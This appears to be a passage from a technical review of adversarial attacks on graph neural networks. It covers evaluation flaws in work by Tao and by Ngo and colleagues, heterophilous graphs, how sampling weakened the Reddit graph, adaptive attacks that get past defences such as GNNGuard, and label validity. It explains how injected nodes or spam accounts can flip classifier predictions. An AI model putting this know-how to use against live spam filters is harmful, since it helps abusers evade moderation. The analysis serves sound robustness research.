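Ngo and colleagues tuned both the victims and the surrogates, trying 2,187 combinations of settings for the GCN victim alone. Tuning the victim instead of using fixed settings changed the misclassification rate by 5.19 percentage points on average, but in no consistent direction. PGD with two edge changes on Cora made the tuned GCN misclassify 48.0% of targets and the fixed one about 36.5%. Tuning GraphSAGE lowered its misclassification rate under Nettack by 18.1 points with five edge changes on Pubmed. The difference never exceeded 2.7 points for a single edge change against a GCN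 on Cora.

Using an untuned victim model doesn't necessarily inflate the attack's success rate. G-NIA's rates might be higher or lower against tuned models, although on Reddit they are already close to the maximum.

Small differences between attacks are hard to interpret when they come from a single data split. Tao and colleagues used one random split and did not report the spread of their results. On Citeseer, G-NIA beat AFGSM against a GCN by only four of the 422 test nodes, and a different split could easily reverse that order.

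Even large differences can be unreliable for some models. With one edge change on Pubmed, Nettack made GIN, another type of GNN, misclassify 33.6% of targets on average, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points across the 15 runs. Randomly picking 50 targets would alone produce a standard deviation of about 7 points at most, so most of the variation must come from the trained models. A paper that trained GIN only once could therefore have reported 10% or 55% even with sound methods.

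### When neighbours usually belong to other classes

Ngo and colleagues also tested two heterophilous graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, in which connected nodes usually belong to different classes. Both consist of Wikipedia pages and the links between them. A marketplace graph whose edges join buyers to sellers would also be heterophilous.

The choice of attack matters far more on the heterophilous graphs than on the citation networks. With one edge change against a GCN on Squirrel, Nettack fooled 1.9% of targets and PR-BCD fooled 69.9%. On Cora, the two attacks were less than three percentage points apart. Averaged over all seven attacks and the undefended models, one change fooled more targets on the heterophilous graphs (34.0%) than on the citation networks (27.8%), but five changes fooled fewer (46.9% compared with 52.2%).

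GNNGuard's results varied just as much. Averaged over the attacks, changing one edge succeeded on 7.4% of targets on Cora, 31.4% on Squirrel and 0% on Chameleon. The Chameleon figure was 0% because the neighbours were so dissimilar that GNNGuard had removed every edge in the graph, so changing one could have no effect.

When an evaluation attacks only correctly classified nodes, a defence can get a perfect score by ignoring the graph, no matter how many nodes it misclassifies as a result. A misclassification rate under attack is therefore hard to judge without the model's accuracy on the clean graph.

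### What sampling did to the Reddit graph

Tao and colleagues cut down their two larger graphs because some GNNs were too slow on the full data. They drew 12,000 Reddit posts at random and kept the largest connected part, which has 10,004 posts averaging 3.7 links each.

Random sampling removes links as well as nodes. If the sample keeps a share $q$ of the nodes, a post with $d$ links in the full graph keeps on average

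$$\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{sample}}] = q\,d$$

The exact reduction in links is uncertain because Tao and colleagues cite two sources for the Reddit data and don't give the full graph's average number of links. The Reddit graph in AFGSM's test, which may be a different version, had almost 150,000 posts with about 70 links each. Drawing 12,000 posts from it would keep about 8% of the nodes, and a post with 70 links would keep five or six of them.

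This makes an attack with one edge much easier. In the one-layer example, if the target's neighbours are as well connected as the target, the injected node's own margin must be below these values:

| Target's links before injection | GCN | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.89 | −5 |
| 70 | −11.83 | −71 |

In the earlier example with 602 continuous attributes, the injected node's own margin reached about −12. That is far more than the attacker needs for a target with four links. For a target with 70 links, it is barely enough against a GCN and far too little against a model that uses a plain average.

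G-NIA's 99.90% success rate on Reddit was measured on a sparse sample of the graph. One injected node would probably succeed less often on the full graph, but nobody can calculate how much less from the sampled results, because a GCN trained on the full graph would also have different weights.

Sampling affected ogbn-products too, evidently breaking the graph into many pieces. Tao and colleagues drew 55,000 products but kept only 10,494, because the other 81% were outside the largest connected component.

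A better way to save time would be to sample the targets and keep everything within two steps of them, along with those nodes' original link counts. A two-layer GCN uses nothing else to classify the targets. SGA already works on a small subgraph around each target. In Ngo and colleagues' tests on a citation network of 169,343 papers, it took about half a second per target after training its surrogate.

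### Attacks that take the defence into account

GNNGuard's low error rates were measured against attacks designed on an undefended surrogate. Such an attack might link a spam account to a genuine account with completely different attributes, and GNNGuard would cut that link. In an adaptive attack, which is designed against the defence itself, the attacker can limit the search to accounts similar enough for the link to survive, then choose the most harmful link.

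If $m_{\text{sur}}$ and $m_{\text{def}}$ are the target's margins on the surrogate and on the defended model, the two attackers solve different problems:

$$\hat{G}_{\text{transfer}} = \arg\min_{G'}\, m_{\text{sur}}(G'), \qquad \hat{G}_{\text{adaptive}} = \arg\min_{G'}\, m_{\text{def}}(G')$$

With the same budget and a perfect search, the adaptive attack can't do worse on the defended model:

$$m_{\text{def}}(\hat{G}_{\text{adaptive}}) \le m_{\text{def}}(\hat{G}_{\text{transfer}})$$

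In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues designed a separate adaptive attack for each of seven popular defences. Some defences clean up the graph, while others change the model's architecture or training. Under both evasion and poisoning, all seven were less robust than their original papers had reported, and an undefended GCN did better than some of them. Almost no earlier paper proposing a defence had tested it with adaptive attacks.

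Injection results fit the same pattern. TDGIA barely affected the best similarity-based defence on Cora until Chen and colleagues added homophily to its objective.

Ngo and colleagues ran one adaptive attack, a version of PR-BCD, against the defences ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, but none against GNNGuard. With two edge changes against RobustGCN on Cora, the adaptive version fooled 49.3% of targets and the ordinary version fooled 58.0%, though Ngo and colleagues describe the differences between the versions as marginal. By the inequality above, a good adaptive attack should at least match the ordinary one on average, so the search probably failed to find the best changes. The result is therefore weak evidence that RobustGCN would withstand a better adaptive attack.

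Some researchers argue that a practical benchmark should assume that neither side knows the other's method. This is reasonable for estimating what an uninformed attacker would achieve, but it is too optimistic for an operator choosing a defence, because an attacker can read about the common defences and design a node that gets past several of them. As a quick first check, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest running a new defence on the changed graphs they collected from their adaptive attacks, which doesn't require designing an attack. A defence that fails this check is not robust, but one that passes still needs to be tested against an adaptive attack designed for it.

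### Should the correct label stay the same?

All these success rates assume that the target's true class stays the same when its neighbourhood changes. A person can look at an altered image and confirm that it still shows a cat, but this is harder to check in a graph, because the links are part of the evidence for the label and sometimes part of its definition.

The assumption that an attack leaves the true label unchanged is wrong for some labels. Suppose the labels are accounts' communities. An account that drops all its old contacts and gains new ones in another community may have moved there. If it has, a model that changes its prediction to the new community is correct, but the experiment counts the change as an error.

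The labels in Tao and colleagues' data are more likely to stay correct after an attack. A Reddit post stays in the community where it was posted, and a new link doesn't change a product's category or a paper's field. Single-node injection also leaves the target's attributes and existing links unchanged, so a spammer who gains one follower is still a spammer.

Even when the label stays the same, the attack may have removed the evidence for it. Suppose that spam and genuine accounts are equally common, that 80% of links join accounts of the same class, and that the filter knows the class of every contact. If the links are otherwise independent, each spam contact makes it four times as likely that an account is spam, and each genuine contact makes it four times less likely. With $n_s$ spam contacts and $n_g$ genuine ones, the odds that the account is spam are

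$$r \times 4^{\,n_s - n_g}$$

where $r$ is the odds based on the account's own attributes. The table shows the odds when the attributes give no clue, so $r = 1$.

| Contacts before the attack | Change | Odds of spam before | Odds of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spam | Add one genuine-looking account | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| One spam | Add one genuine-looking account | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| None | Add one genuine-looking account | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
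| Two spam | Remove both, add two genuine | 16 to 1 | 1 to 16 |

In the first row, an ideal filter would still label the account as spam, because one contact can change the odds by at most a factor of four, however genuine it looks. A GCN has a real weakness here because it has no such limit, and an injected node with a sufficiently extreme margin flips its prediction.

Even the ideal filter gets the last row wrong. Nettack's original budget is large enough to allow this change, so some of its successes reflect missing evidence rather than a flaw in the model. The same applies to injection when the target has no contacts, because a filter that ignored the account's first contact would also make more mistakes on honest users.

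Success rates would be easier to interpret if researchers compared the victim model with an ideal classifier that uses the true class probabilities. They can do this on artificial graphs, where they set those probabilities, but not on the Reddit graph, where the probabilities are unknown.

### From public graphs to a live system

Tao et al. and Ngo et al. used public research data, so their results don't reflect the obstacles an attacker would face on a live social network. The researchers had the complete graph, could control each change exactly, and had no operator watching for attacks.

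Ngo and colleagues did measure one obstacle, the size of the graph. On the citation network of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. Nettack needed about 21 minutes per target, and FGA and PGD ran out of memory because they store a number for every possible edge. An attacker who injects one node and links it directly to the target avoids most of this computing time and memory use, because they have to optimise only the new node's attributes.

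An operator could measure the remaining obstacles on their own network by opening test accounts and counting how many labels change. A separate team without access to the filter's parameters would write the profiles and send the contact requests. Repeating the count after each retraining would show how long the changes last. Some labels would change anyway, so estimating the harm done by careful design would require a control group of ordinary new accounts linked to similar targets.
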